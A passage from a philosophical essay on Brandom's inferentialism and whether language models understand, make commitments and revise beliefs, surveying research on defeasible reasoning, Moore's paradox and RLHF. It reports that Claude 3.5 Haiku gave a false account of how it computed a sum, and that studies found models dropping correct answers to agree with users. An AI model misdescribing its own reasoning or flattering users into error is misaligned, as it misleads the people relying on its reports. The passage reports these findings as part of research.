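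Researchers have been running simpler experiments of this kind since the 1990s. In Luc Steels's Talking Heads experiment, software agents looked through cameras at coloured shapes on a whiteboard. One agent chose a shape and produced a word for it, inventing one if necessary, and another guessed which shape the first had chosen. If the guess was wrong, the first agent indicated the right shape, and both adjusted the strength of their associations between words and features. The agents built up a shared vocabulary that nobody had programmed in.

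Angeliki Lazaridou, Alexander Peysakhovich and Marco Baroni (2017) trained pairs of neural networks on a similar game in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*. Both networks saw the same two photographs, but only the sender received information about which was the target. The sender sent a single symbol, the receiver picked a photograph, and both were rewarded if the choice was right. They learned to succeed almost every time. Diane Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) found that networks trained on photographs could still play the game successfully when the pictures were random noise. The networks had found some way of telling images apart that need not have depended on what the photographs showed, so their success does not establish that they had developed words for things like dogs and boats.

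Satwik Kottur and colleagues (2017) looked for a code with reusable parts, such as separate symbols for colour and shape. Their agents exchanged symbols about 64 objects, each with a colour, a shape and a style. When the agents had plenty of symbols, they tended to use a different one for each object, so red objects had no symbol in common. Symbols for separate features appeared only after the researchers restricted the vocabulary and limited one agent's memory.

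These experiments show that machines can settle on a shared code without anyone assigning meanings to the signals. But nothing in the games requires an agent to draw a conclusion from a signal, challenge it or take it back, so the experiments do not show that machines can make claims to one another. In the neural-network versions, the researchers also decide what counts as success by setting the reward. Steels's agents come a little closer to Brandom's picture, since one agent's response helps to correct another. An experiment on Brandom's question would need a task in which agents could receive conflicting messages and do better by finding out which messages to reject.

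Even if the warehouse robots did everything described above, a sceptic could say that they were only adjusting their behaviour, in ways that fitted many rules. Hattiangadi made the same objection about John and Emma, who had no concepts yet. If the objection shows that the robots' messages have no content, it also shows that our ancestors could not have given content to theirs. Brandom believes that our ancestors did, so he can't use this objection against machines alone. In the interview, he also talks about people programming computers to form communities that would confer content, so he does not seem to think that being designed by us would disqualify them.

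### Building talk from simpler abilities

Brandom had been more doubtful about machines in chapter 3 of *Between Saying and Doing* (2008). He asked there whether an algorithm could build the ability to talk from abilities that do not already involve talking. He later summarised the chapter's argument in an interview with Richard Marshall for *3:AM Magazine*.

Brandom uses long division as his model for what he calls algorithmic elaboration. A pupil who can multiply and subtract can learn to divide 952 by 7 by following a list of instructions. She finds the largest multiple of 7 that is no more than 9, subtracts it, brings down the next digit and repeats the procedure until no digits are left. At some points the next instruction depends on the answer to a yes/no question, such as whether the multiple she has tried is too big. She gets 136 without needing any arithmetical ability beyond those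 she started with.

He then restates the thesis of artificial intelligence in these terms. It says that there is a set of abilities that meets two conditions:

- A system could have each of these abilities without taking part in any discursive practice.
- An algorithm could combine them into an autonomous discursive practice, which is a language game that someone could play without playing any other.

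Without the first condition the thesis would be trivial, because the set could simply include the ability to talk.

Brandom's version differs from the older programme that Haugeland named "Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence". Hubert Dreyfus and Haugeland objected that the older programme required engineers to write down as rules everything that people know how to do, including skills that nobody can put into words. Brandom's version avoids this objection because its basic abilities can include such skills. A machine might recognise faces, for example, even if nobody can state a rule for doing so. A critic of Brandom therefore has to find something that every speaker can do and that no algorithm could build from abilities like these.

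### Knowing what to ignore

Brandom's candidate is the ability to update one's beliefs. A new fact may undermine an inference that was good before, as the holiday undermined Mina's inference from "Monday" to "open". But most new facts make no difference, and a speaker has to know this too. In another chapter, Brandom describes a hungry lioness about to chase an antelope. She would still chase it if it were Tuesday, or if a beetle on a distant tree climbed a little higher, but not if her heart stopped.

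Computer scientists know a version of this difficulty as the frame problem. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes noticed that, when they described an action in logic, they also had to state everything that the action left unchanged. If the action was painting a box, for example, they had to state that painting the box does not move it. Logicians later found concise ways to state these facts, but philosophers saw a wider problem about how any thinker picks out what is relevant.

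Dennett illustrated the wider problem in 1984 with a story about robots trying to rescue a battery from a room with a bomb in it. One robot knows that the bomb is on the same wagon as the battery, but it pulls the wagon out without inferring that the bomb will come too. Its successor works through the consequences of moving the wagon, and the bomb goes off while it is still deducing that the walls will stay the same colour. The designers tell a third robot to ignore irrelevant consequences, but the bomb goes off while it sits outside the room listing thousands of them to ignore.

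Brandom makes the problem harder by borrowing an example from Fodor. A particle is a "fridgeon" whenever Fodor's refrigerator is on. When the refrigerator switches on, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon, and hardly anyone needs to revise a belief about any of them. Since there are endlessly many properties like this, a speaker must ignore nearly all the changes that any event brings about. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

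1. Anyone who can talk must be able to update her beliefs, so she must be able to ignore a vast number of such properties.
2. She can ignore only what she is able to attend to.
3. Only someone with a language can attend to properties like being a fridgeon, because it takes a language to put together the descriptions that pick them out.
4. So only someone who can talk has the ability to ignore that talking requires.
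5. So an algorithm is unlikely to build the ability to talk from abilities that creatures without language could have.

The second step depends on the difference between ignoring something and being oblivious to it. A parrot is oblivious to fridgeons. A speaker normally ignores them, but if someone bet her that there were no fridgeons in her kitchen, she could start thinking about them at once. The difference is real, and the step seems right.

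The move from the fourth step to the fifth is weaker. A pupil who can only multiply and subtract can't yet do long division, but an algorithm can still build long division from what she can do. Similarly, even if no creature without a language can ignore fridgeons, an algorithm might supply the language and the ability to ignore them together. Algorithms are good at combining a few simple parts into endlessly many descriptions. The remaining difficulty is selecting the relevant descriptions without checking them all, which Dennett's third robot could not do. That is a good reason to expect the engineering to be hard, but it does not show that it is impossible. Brandom claimed no more than this when he told Marshall that the book gives "reasons for skepticism about the feasibility" of the project.

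In the 2018 interview he said that a reasoner in conversation need not worry about possible objections until somebody brings them "out onto the table". This resembles the default entitlement that Tom gave Mina when she said that the pharmacy was open. She didn't have to rule out holidays, floods and strikes before she spoke, because Tom could raise any of them. A machine in conversation could also rely on people to raise objections. It would get less help when working alone, and Dennett's first robot had nobody to tell it that the bomb would come out with the battery.

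Brandom also complained in 2018 that there were no good formal representations of inferences that new information can defeat. The logic he developed with Hlobil now provides one, and Topos Institute expects it to have consequences for artificial intelligence. But the logic takes the good material inferences as given. A machine could use the logic to work out what follows from them, but it would still have to produce the right ones when it needed them.

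### Does it matter that language models are trained?

People learn to talk through training, which Brandom contrasts with algorithmic elaboration. A trainer shows a learner something and corrects the learner's response, and they repeat this until the learner's responses change. Most children who can count can learn to add this way. But training works only because of what the learners happen to be like. Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who learns to add 2 each time and does so correctly up to 1,000, but then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012 and thinks he is going on in the same way. An algorithm leaves less room for this kind of divergence, because anything that has the basic abilities and carries out the steps in order will get the result.

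Language models seem to belong on the training side of this contrast, because nobody wrote them instructions for holding a conversation. Developers corrected the models' errors, much as a trainer corrects a pupil's. One might conclude that Brandom's argument applies only to programs that people write by hand.

A trained model is itself an algorithm in Brandom's sense, even though training rather than a programmer produced it. It multiplies and adds numbers and moves from one instruction to the next, which a pocket calculator can do without taking part in any discursive practice. If a language model can really make claims and defend them, then its algorithm produces the ability to talk from abilities that do not presuppose talking, which Brandom doubted was feasible.

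A defender of Brandom could say that he wanted a breakdown of the ability to talk that would explain that ability. The instructions for long division explain why a pupil gets the right answer. A list of the billions of multiplications in a language model would not explain why the model stops outputting that the pharmacy is open once it is given the information about the holiday. On this reading, the argument is about whether such a breakdown can explain thinking, and a trained model might think without giving us one. The argument is then more plausible, but it no longer gives a reason to doubt that machines can think.

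In 2018, Brandom said that neural networks had solved problems that explicit programming handled badly, but that it was not clear whether defeasible inference was "a problem of the right shape for them". He added that we don't understand our own abilities well enough to say. People can now find out by testing whether a language model drops a conclusion when new information undermines it and keeps it when the new information is irrelevant.

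When someone asks a language model whether a pharmacy will be open on Monday, its training makes some continuations likely, such as a warning about public holidays, and others very unlikely, such as a remark about fridgeons. The model does not go through a list of irrelevant facts, as Dennett's third robot did. Its training has this effect largely because the people who wrote the text mentioned holidays when they mattered and left out nearly everything else. If the method works, it helps a machine join our practice, where people have already done much of the work of deciding what is relevant. A group of machines starting from meaningless signals would have no such text to learn from.

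## Do language models follow rules of inference or only match patterns?

If someone asks a current language model whether a pharmacy that opens on weekdays will be open next Monday, it will probably say yes. If they add that Monday is a public holiday, the model will probably change its answer. Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* uses a simpler example, in which a model answers that Paris is the capital of France. That answer supports some conclusions and rules out others, and the model can adjust it when challenged.

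Inferentialists on both sides of the debate accept that models behave like this. One side thinks a system that does this widely and well enough has mastered the rules of inference that give words their meaning. The other thinks the model only reproduces patterns in human writing, where public holidays and closed shops often appear together, and is not answerable to any rule.

### Can text teach every concept?

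Ryan Simonelli gives the boldest argument for understanding in "Sapience without sentience" (2026). In outline, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To have a concept is to have mastered the inferential role of a word that expresses it.
2. Training on text can in principle be enough for mastering the inferential role of any word.
3. So a model trained on nothing but text could in principle have any concept, and could understand what it says on any subject.

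Simonelli does not conclude that such a model would be conscious. Sapience comes with sentience in every familiar case, but he thinks that a language model, or at least a future one, might be sapient without being sentient.

Brandom would accept something close to the first premise, but "mastered" is ambiguous. A learner might have mastered the role of "holiday" if she reliably moves from the right premises to the right conclusions. Or she might also have to treat those moves as correct, which makes her responsible for correcting her mistakes. Text could be enough to produce the reliable habit but not the responsibility, and the critics' case depends on that difference.

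The second premise looks least plausible for perceptual concepts like red, because Brandom counts calling things red on sight as part of the word's role. Simonelli had already defended hyper-inferentialism, which Brandom rejects, in "How to Be a Hyper-Inferentialist" (2023). A defender of the premise can point out that people write a lot about when they may report colours. A model can learn from text that someone looking at a tomato in daylight is entitled to say it is red, and that someone looking at it under a yellow street lamp is not. It can then reason about colour reports without being able to make any. Similarly, a sports lawyer blind from birth might know the offside rule better than any linesman.

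Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found some support for this in 2021. They compared the distances between colour words in the internal representations of models trained only on text with the distances between the colours in a standard map of human colour perception. The two sets of distances corresponded significantly, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. So text carries more of the structure of colour than one might expect. But the lawyer still can't call an offside, and Simonelli's conclusion covers "red" only if knowing the rule for a report can count as mastering it.

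### Inferences that nobody programmed

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, make a more cautious case. They think Brandom's theory of meaning fits the way language models work better than the usual choice, distributional semantics, mainly because language models make material inferences. In distributional semantics, a word's meaning is its pattern of occurrence among other words.

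Programmers of older AI systems had to write the logical rules by hand. A language model learns from its training text to go from "This is an apple" to "This is a fruit" without being given the premise that all apples are fruit. Arai and Tsugawa also give the example of someone who has twenty dollars and concludes that she can buy a twenty-dollar paperback. She doesn't first establish that there is a bookshop within reach, although she would drop the conclusion on a desert island.

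They add that models are imperfect at formal logic. That contrast has weakened as models have become good at mathematics, but their argument doesn't depend on it. Logical expressivism implies only that material inferences come first and that speakers can later use logical words to state them. A system that learned both the inferences and the logical words from human writing could fit that order.

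Their reply to Fodor and Lepore is less convincing. Fodor and Lepore objected that an inferentialist has to count "Brown cows are dangerous" as part of the meaning of "brown cow" if people make that inference, even though it depends on facts about cows. Arai and Tsugawa answer that a language model receives both "All bachelors are unmarried" and "Brown cows are dangerous" as text, with no label to show which is true by meaning alone. They conclude that the model cannot distinguish the two kinds of truth, and that this is what one should expect if Quine was right that the distinction is unclear.

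But the form in which a model receives sentences in training does not determine what it can do with them later. Children don't hear labelled sentences either. Sellars tested inferences about copper by asking whether they would still hold in other circumstances, and we can ask a model similar questions. Would a brown cow that a farmer had reared by hand still be dangerous? Would a man who married still be a bachelor? If a model answers such questions well, it can draw a distinction that nobody marked in its training text. Arai and Tsugawa warn against the redescription fallacy, but they come close to committing it here.

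They also propose a consensus theory of truth for language models, which ties truth to agreement. Agreement enters through the model's interactions with people and through the human feedback in post-training. They reject a theory of meaning based on conditions in the outside world because they think truth for a model is relative to its training data.

If truth for a model is whatever the people who rate its answers agree on, a popular error can become true. Suppose most raters believe that humans use only a tenth of their brains, and give low ratings to answers that deny it. This view of truth does not fit well with Brandom, who denies that agreement among people could have made whales fish. A defender could appeal instead to the agreement that people would reach after unlimited open discussion, as Habermas once did, but the raters' actual verdicts might be far from that agreement.

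Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge significant tensions between inferentialism and how language models process text. Brandom's theory is about whole claims and the people responsible for them, while a model multiplies long lists of numbers that don't correspond neatly to words, let alone to claims. They also try to stay neutral on whether models have intentions or other mental states. Their argument gives some reason to describe the content of a model's outputs in terms of inference, but it doesn't show that the model is committed to anything.

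### Wolfendale on rumours

The philosopher Pete Wolfendale accepts that distinction between producing meaningful outputs and having commitments of one's own. He was replying to Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors, who argued in 2021 that language models are "stochastic parrots" that recombine patterns in text without understanding it. Belshaw reports in *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"* that Wolfendale agrees current models lack beliefs, intentions and a stable view of the world, but denies that this makes their outputs meaningless.

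Most people can talk about black holes and bowel cancer without having seen either because they rely on communities of experts. Wolfendale thinks that a model which compresses human language might pick up some content in the same way. He compares the model's outputs to rumours. A rumour can change as it spreads until it means something no single person intended, yet someone who hears it can still understand it, question it and try to trace its source.

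He also objects to treating meaning as all or nothing, since people often gossip or talk carelessly and later revise what they said. He thinks the important difference is that we can ask people for reasons, and the exchange can change their views. Models belong to our language community but are not full participants in it.

The comparison with rumours explains how words can have content when nobody takes responsibility for them. It fits a long conversation less well, because a user can ask a model to justify its claim that the pharmacy will be shut and get a relevant answer, which is impossible with a rumour. In that respect, the model is more like the person who passes on the rumour than the rumour itself. Wolfendale can reply that this person has a view that the exchange might change, while the model only produces another output. Whether that is true depends partly on how stable the model's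 answers are when people challenge them.

### Conforming to a rule and following one

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, sets out and extends the main inferentialist argument against the claim that language models understand language. The central claim of the article he discusses is that they don't, because they do not take part in the practices that make up the space of reasons. On this view, language models conform to the rules of inference without following them, and to think otherwise is to fall back into regularism, since no regularity, however sophisticated, amounts to a norm.

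Sambrotta also rejects the compromise view that a model is like a child who has grasped only some of the rules of inference. He argues that a model responds to a different kind of norm, concerning which words tend to occur together, and that getting better at responding to those norms would not bring it any closer to grasping the norms of inference.

The contrast between following rules of inference and matching patterns is flawed, because the words people write together depend on the inferences they make. Suppose a model has to predict how a writer will continue after "Today is Monday, but it's a public holiday, so the pharmacy". To predict such sentences well across many unfamiliar cases, it has to register what counts against a pharmacy being open. It can do this even if its task is to predict the next word, just as a chess player can think about checkmate when her task is to choose the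 next move. Sambrotta is right that registering a pattern is not the same as being bound by a norm, but we can't infer which pattern a model learned from the fact that it learned it statistically.

### What goes on when a network adds

"Only matching patterns" sometimes means repeating stored examples, and researchers can test whether a network is doing that. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small network of the same general type as a language model to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using 30 per cent of the possible sums. For a long time it did well only on those sums, but with further training it got nearly all the others right too. The researchers examined its workings and found that it represented numbers as rotations around a circle and added them by combining the rotations.

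That network had stopped relying on stored answers and was using a general method. This wouldn't satisfy Kripke's sceptic. If a damaged connection made the network answer 5 to a sum it hadn't been trained on, its mechanism would explain why it gave that answer but wouldn't make the answer a mistake. We call it a mistake because the researchers wanted a network that adds. So a general method shows that a system does more than store examples, but it doesn't supply the norm that Sambrotta thinks is missing.

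Large models complicate the question further because they can also explain their answers. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025) traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the method taught in school, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1.

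The model's explanation was a false account of what happened inside it. It looks like imitation, since people who explain sums usually mention carrying. But it was also a sound justification of the answer. A cashier may see at a glance that two prices come to 95, and work through the columns only when a customer doubts her. For an inferentialist, the column addition can be a good reason for her answer even if it played no part in producing it. It matters more whether she would give up the answer if the columns gave a different total. The same question applies to the model, and tracing how it got to 95 does not answer it.

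### Is feedback a sanction?

Sambrotta thinks the way people learn language supports his view. When adults treat a child's remarks as right or wrong, he thinks they treat her as someone who has undertaken a commitment and must answer for it, and so initiate her into a practice. Post-training also corrects a model, but on his account it only calibrates the model to reproduce regularities.

The procedure itself is fairly simple. Arai and Tsugawa describe the common version, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People first compare several answers to the same request and rank them. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers that people preferred. For a request x, a preferred answer y₁ and a less preferred answer y₂, training tries to make this quantity as small as possible on average:

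- loss = −ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here r is the score, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the reward model scores the preferred answer one point higher than the other, the loss is about 0.31. If it scores the preferred answer one point lower, the loss is about 1.31, and training adjusts the scores to reduce it. Finally, developers train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with:

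- objective = average of [r(x, y) − β × (distance from the starting model)]

The number β sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model might start producing strange outputs that happen to score well instead of ordinary language.

In this process, the language model receives only a score, without the rater's reasons. A rater may prefer the answer that mentions the holiday because it is right, or because it is longer and sounds more careful. Thousands of such choices could fit both "Give the answer that the evidence supports" and "Give the answer that raters will like", just as Emma's punishments of John fitted more than one commitment.

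Other training methods use more than approval. On many mathematical and programming tasks, developers reward answers that pass an automatic check, and being agreeable does not help a program pass its tests. In constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues described in 2022, the model criticises a draft answer in light of a written principle and revises it, and developers then train the model on the revision. Here the training material includes something with the form of a reason, although a critic can still say that the principle affects the model only by changing its weights.

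That reply would also rule out norm-following in humans, because human learning is a causal process too. When a father tells his daughter that the animal in the field is a cow and not a horse, the correction changes the connections in her brain. In *Denotation Without Answerability*, the blogger anotherpanacea makes a related point about arguments that appeal to how language models work. Perhaps no part of a model has attitudes or intentions, but a description of firing neurons doesn't mention them either, and humans have them.

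Sambrotta could say the difference lies in what the corrector thinks she is doing. A father treats his daughter as someone who said something, whereas a rater who clicks on the better of two answers may think she is improving a product. But suppose a second group of raters made the same choices for an identical model while sincerely thinking of it as a pupil. The two models would end up with the same weights. Brandom could say their statuses differed, because statuses depend on people's attitudes, but it would be odd to say that only one had learned what "cow" means.

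In *If God Looked Into AIs*, Sambrotta (2023) suggests another difference. Learning a rule requires that others can sanction the learner, and today's machines cannot appreciate punishment or reward as such. He mentions the worry that machines cannot suffer, but if suffering is necessary, that would be a problem for his view that understanding language needs no special ingredient of subjective experience. Brandom also counts loss of credibility as a sanction, which requires instead that the speaker can tell that her standing has changed and can try to recover it.

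On that view, we should look for sanctions in conversations rather than in post-training. During a conversation, a user can object to what the model told her, stop relying on it, or accept the model's defence, while the weights normally stay fixed. Early human training also includes a lot of bare calibration. The child in Sellars's account said "green" at green things from habit long before she could give reasons. Her training counts as an initiation because of what she could later do, including telling her teachers that they were wrong. If a model could find and explain a mistake in its raters' preferences, calibration would have produced at least that one of the abilities that initiation produces.

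### Can facts about training settle the matter?

The title of Sambrotta's earlier paper comes from Wittgenstein, who remarked that God could not have found out whom we were speaking of by looking into our minds. Sambrotta takes this to show that following a rule does not consist in having the right inner state. So a computer would have to follow the rules of language to count as a language user, whatever its programs and internal representations.

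This conclusion creates a problem for one part of Sambrotta's later argument, the claim that training gives models nothing but "statistical distributions and probabilistic associations." That claim is about what models have inside them. If we cannot establish that a mind follows a rule by looking inside it, we cannot rule this out for a model by looking inside it either. So even if the claim is true, by Sambrotta's own standard it doesn't settle whether models follow rules.

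He has a better version of the argument, which is about the practice around the model. He argues that nobody holds the model responsible, either during post-training or afterwards. This is at least the right sort of fact for an inferentialist to appeal to. But the claim is about how people treat models now, and they could treat them differently without changing the models' weights.

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) consider the strategy of explaining away a model's apparent mental states by giving another account of what causes its behaviour. They think this strategy seriously challenges ambitious claims about models, but isn't a conclusive case against attributing any mental states to them. For an inferentialist, the strategy is mostly relevant indirectly, because it affects how we interpret tests of reasoning. If a model has seen a question and its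 answer many times, its success on that question is poor evidence that it can reason. We can therefore use facts about training to decide which tests to trust, but not as a substitute for testing.

### Who settles the standing of a move?

A critic can avoid the problem by giving up the argument from training altogether. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, does so. He describes conversation with a language model as a new kind of language game in which only one side carries the norms. The model produces outputs that people can use as claims or reasons, and people then decide what standing they have. He gives three conditions that define this asymmetry:

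- Only the receiver enforces correctness.
- Only the human participants are accountable.
- The practical standing of any output depends entirely on whether people take it up.

Fenoglio thinks that these conditions hold however capable the model is. On his account, someone who undertakes a commitment occupies a position in which others can challenge and sanction them, and they bear the consequences of losing an entitlement. Behaviour can't show that a system occupies this position. He applies this even to experiments in which researchers planted a concept in a model's internal activity and the model could sometimes report it. He argues that a system might report its own states reliably without being committed to its reports.

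The first condition is hard to reconcile with some ordinary uses of language models. Suppose a programmer says that her code handles empty files, and a model reviewing the code points to a line where it doesn't. She sees that the model is right and withdraws her claim. Fenoglio can say that the programmer enforced the standard herself, since the model's objection counted only because she accepted it. But the same is true of a human colleague's objection, which she could also have ignored. If her acceptance shows that she alone enforced the standard, then human reviewers don't enforce standards either.

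The second condition is stronger. If the programmer keeps making false claims about her code, her colleagues will stop trusting her and she may lose her job, whereas if the model does so, the company will replace it and nobody will think it owed them an apology. The importance of this difference depends on why people treat the two differently, and Fenoglio's theory makes that hard to ask. He says that, by design, no behavioural evidence could satisfy his criterion. He also leaves open whether future institutions might give artificial systems a position among those who reason. But if nothing a machine does bears on whether it holds that position, it is unclear what those institutions should consider before they admit one.

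Whether people grant such a position depends partly on what the candidate can do. Parents talk to a baby as if she could answer well before she can, and this is part of how she learns. A child may talk to a doll in the same way, but he learns nothing from the doll and eventually stops. Parents keep talking to the baby because she starts to respond in ways that make sense as answers. So even if people confer the status, the candidate's abilities help explain why conferring it works in some cases and fails in others.

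Fenoglio is right that ability alone does not confer a status, since a brilliant law student is not yet a judge. An inferentialist who uses this point against machines has to decide whether understanding is more like being a judge or knowing the law. Brandom's account includes both, because it defines understanding as a practical ability but requires a practice in which others assess how someone exercises it. Simonelli emphasises the ability and Fenoglio the assessment, so evidence that seems decisive to one may seem irrelevant to the other.

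### Keeping to a goal when conditions change

One proposal that brings behaviour back into the argument is that a system shows a commitment by changing its strategy to keep to a goal when the constraints change. Suppose a user asks a model to plan a trip that her father can make in a wheelchair. The model chooses a direct train, which the railway then cancels. If the model is tracking the goal, it will check whether the station where he would have to change trains has a lift. If it is only producing a typical itinerary, it may suggest the next train without accounting for the wheelchair.

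Tests like this can distinguish between rules that fit ordinary conversation equally well. If a model's answers follow the evidence even when raters would prefer a different answer, "Give the answer that the evidence supports" describes the model better than "Give the answer that raters will like". No finite series of tests can exclude every strange rule that fits the results, but the same is true of Kripke's tests for human addition, and people can still find out who can add.

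As a criterion of commitment, though, the proposal includes too much. A chess program that loses its queen will change its strategy and keep playing for a win, but hardly anyone would say that it has therefore made a claim. Keeping to a goal is also different from being committed to a claim in Brandom's sense. A defence lawyer may find a new argument for acquittal each time the prosecution refutes the last one, but this doesn't show that she believes her client is innocent. Someone who believes a claim because of the evidence should be willing to drop it if that evidence is refuted.

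A better test would change the reasons for a claim as well as the obstacles to a goal. It would check whether the model finds new support when there is some, and whether it otherwise withdraws the claim and anything it had inferred from it. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, tried something similar on one answer from one model, treating its opening position as a set of commitments. He pushed the discussion towards moral terms, then told the model to assume an empirical finding that conflicted with one of its optimistic premises. The model remained coherent and could discuss revising its view, but in his judgement it did not clearly take responsibility for withdrawing anything. One answer is too little evidence for a general verdict, and people can also talk about changing their minds without fully doing so.

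## Do current systems keep, defend and withdraw their commitments?

Muhammad examined one answer closely. Other researchers have put thousands of questions to many models. Few of them mention Brandom, but their experiments test most of what he expects of a speaker, including noticing when her claims conflict and standing by a retraction the next day.

### Noticing a clash

*Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) describes a simple way to test whether a model detects incompatibility. The model answers whether a conclusion follows from some premises and, in a separate query, whether the conclusion's negation follows from the same premises. A model that always answered yes would get all the valid inferences right on an ordinary test, but would contradict itself on every item of this one.

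Models can also miss the consequences of what they have learned. Lukas Berglund and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent's name only 33 per cent of the time. GPT-4 is long out of date. Even models of that period could reverse a fact given in the prompt, so this looks more like a failure of recall than of reasoning. Many people who could name a film star's mother would likewise not recognise her name on its own.

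The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out a subtler kind of clash in 1942. Nobody can sensibly say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves may be true. The speaker commits herself to the claim by asserting it, then disowns it. A system that judges such sentences well seems to know something about what asserting does, as well as what the words mean.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested these sentences on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They gave each of 200 statements, such as that a side gate is closed, three endings: "but I don't believe that", "but that's okay" and "but it isn't". They then asked the models whether someone called Robin would make sense if she sincerely said each sentence. Overall, the models accepted the harmless sentence most often, Moore's sentence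 less often and the contradiction least often. People had ranked the three in the same order in an earlier study, and only Haiku with its reasoning switched on ranked them differently.

Rewording Moore's sentence did not make the models more willing to accept it, so they were not just reacting to a familiar string of words. They also took account of what Robin was doing. In one version, she is a pupil who has to read a sentence aloud from a worksheet and add a comment of her own, so she can say that the gate is closed without vouching for it. This version raised the models' acceptance of Moore's sentence by 53 percentage points with reasoning on and 40 with it off, but raised their acceptance of the harmless sentence by only 6 and 15 points.

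Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the models reach these verdicts by reasoning about the speaker. They asked each model which sentences Robin might utter in each of twelve situations and, separately, which of those situations she might be in if she uttered Moore's sentence. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but cannot bring herself to believe it. Most of the models answered that she would not utter Moore's sentence there. But when they were told that she had uttered it, they answered that she might well be in that situation. With reasoning on, such mismatches occurred in 27 to 58 per cent of the situations where a model's own answers had ruled the sentence out, depending on the model family. The models' written reasoning also tended to cite a rule, and the Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 per cent of cases. Zheng and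 colleagues conclude that models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers.

The mismatch is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a listener can reasonably allow for speakers who talk in ways she would not. Someone who would never say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it" can still work out what a frightened friend means by it. Zheng and colleagues compare models with people only on how they rank sentences, so people's answers to the two questionnaires might not match either.

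### When a new fact defeats a conclusion

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests defeasible reasoning with made-up words, so that models cannot rely on remembered facts. A model might be told that Atools normally glow and that Kitylu is an Atool, and conclude that Kitylu glows. It then receives more facts, one at a time. Some support the conclusion, some defeat it and some are irrelevant. After each fact, the model is asked whether the conclusion holds, and it may answer "unknown". In problems about general rules with exceptions, it is also asked whether the fact strengthened or weakened the case.

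Across 900 conversations with nine models, most models handled supporting facts much better than defeating ones. The gap was largest for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In the problems about rules and exceptions, it answered correctly about 97 per cent of the time when a fact supported its earlier conclusion, and 3.5 per cent of the time when a fact defeated it. GPT-5 mini correctly classified 95.4 per cent of the defeating facts as weakening the case, but gave the right answer after only 20.3 per cent of them, apparently because it kept its earlier conclusion.

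The scoring and the order of the questions both make these figures less damning. The test marks a model wrong if it retreats from "yes" to "unknown" when the formal procedure gives "no", although for Brandom losing entitlement to a claim does not commit a speaker to its opposite. Sadhu and colleagues report that several models kept saying "yes", but the accuracy figures do not separate this error from a retreat to "unknown". The order of the questions also affected the results. When Sadhu and colleagues asked about the effect of a fact before asking about the conclusion, Google's Gemma 4 31B recognised only 26 per cent of the defeating facts, down from 97 per cent. So the models did not reliably grasp the objections they failed to act on.

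GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini date from 2025, and OpenAI has since released newer models. Two of Google's newer Gemma 4 models did far better on the same problems, with a gap of 8 or 9 points between supporting and defeating facts, though a smaller Gemma 4 model had a gap of 60. Reasoning before answering can also help: Qwen3-32B had a gap of 67 points without it and less than one point with it. But GPT-5 mini also reasons before answering, and its gap was 67 points.

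Models varied just as much in how well they ignored irrelevant facts. In problems about categories and their members, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly changed its answer after 36 per cent of the irrelevant facts, and GPT-5.1 after fewer than 1 per cent. Brandom thought ignoring irrelevant facts would be especially hard for a machine. But a system that never changed its answers would also score perfectly, so this score is informative only alongside the score for defeating facts. In the category problems, GPT-5.1 responded to defeating facts much more often, and its gap fell to 25 points.

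Sadhu and colleagues did not test people, but a simpler experiment by the psychologist Ruth Byrne in 1989 gives some idea of how people might do. Byrne told her subjects that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to write, and that she has one to write. From this, 96 per cent concluded that she would study late. When Byrne added that the woman will study late there if the library stays open, only 38 per cent drew the conclusion. When she added instead that the woman will study late if she has a textbook to read, 96 per cent still drew it, so people could tell which addition affected the conclusion.

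But Byrne's subjects knew about libraries, whereas Atools are made up and nobody knows anything about them. Made-up words stop a model from repeating a remembered answer, but they also keep it from using the material inferences that language models are supposed to have learned from text. A model that reasons badly about Atools may still reason well about pharmacies and holidays. For an inferentialist, the ability to reason about pharmacies is what matters for understanding "pharmacy".

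### Standing firm and giving way

A user who asks "Are you sure?" has given no reason against the answer, so on Brandom's account the speaker is still entitled to it. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model gives up a correct answer to agree with a user. But a speaker may also respond to the question by checking the answer, and should change it if it was wrong. A study therefore has to count changes in both directions. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports that a 2025 study by Aaron Fanous and colleagues found what they called sycophantic behaviour in 58.2 per cent of cases. The models went from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7 per cent of cases.

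In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) measured both kinds of change in small open models. He asked each model a multiple-choice question, told it "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", let it write a reply, and then read off its final answer. The results depended on how long the reply could be.

| Model | Longest reply, in tokens | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
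|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
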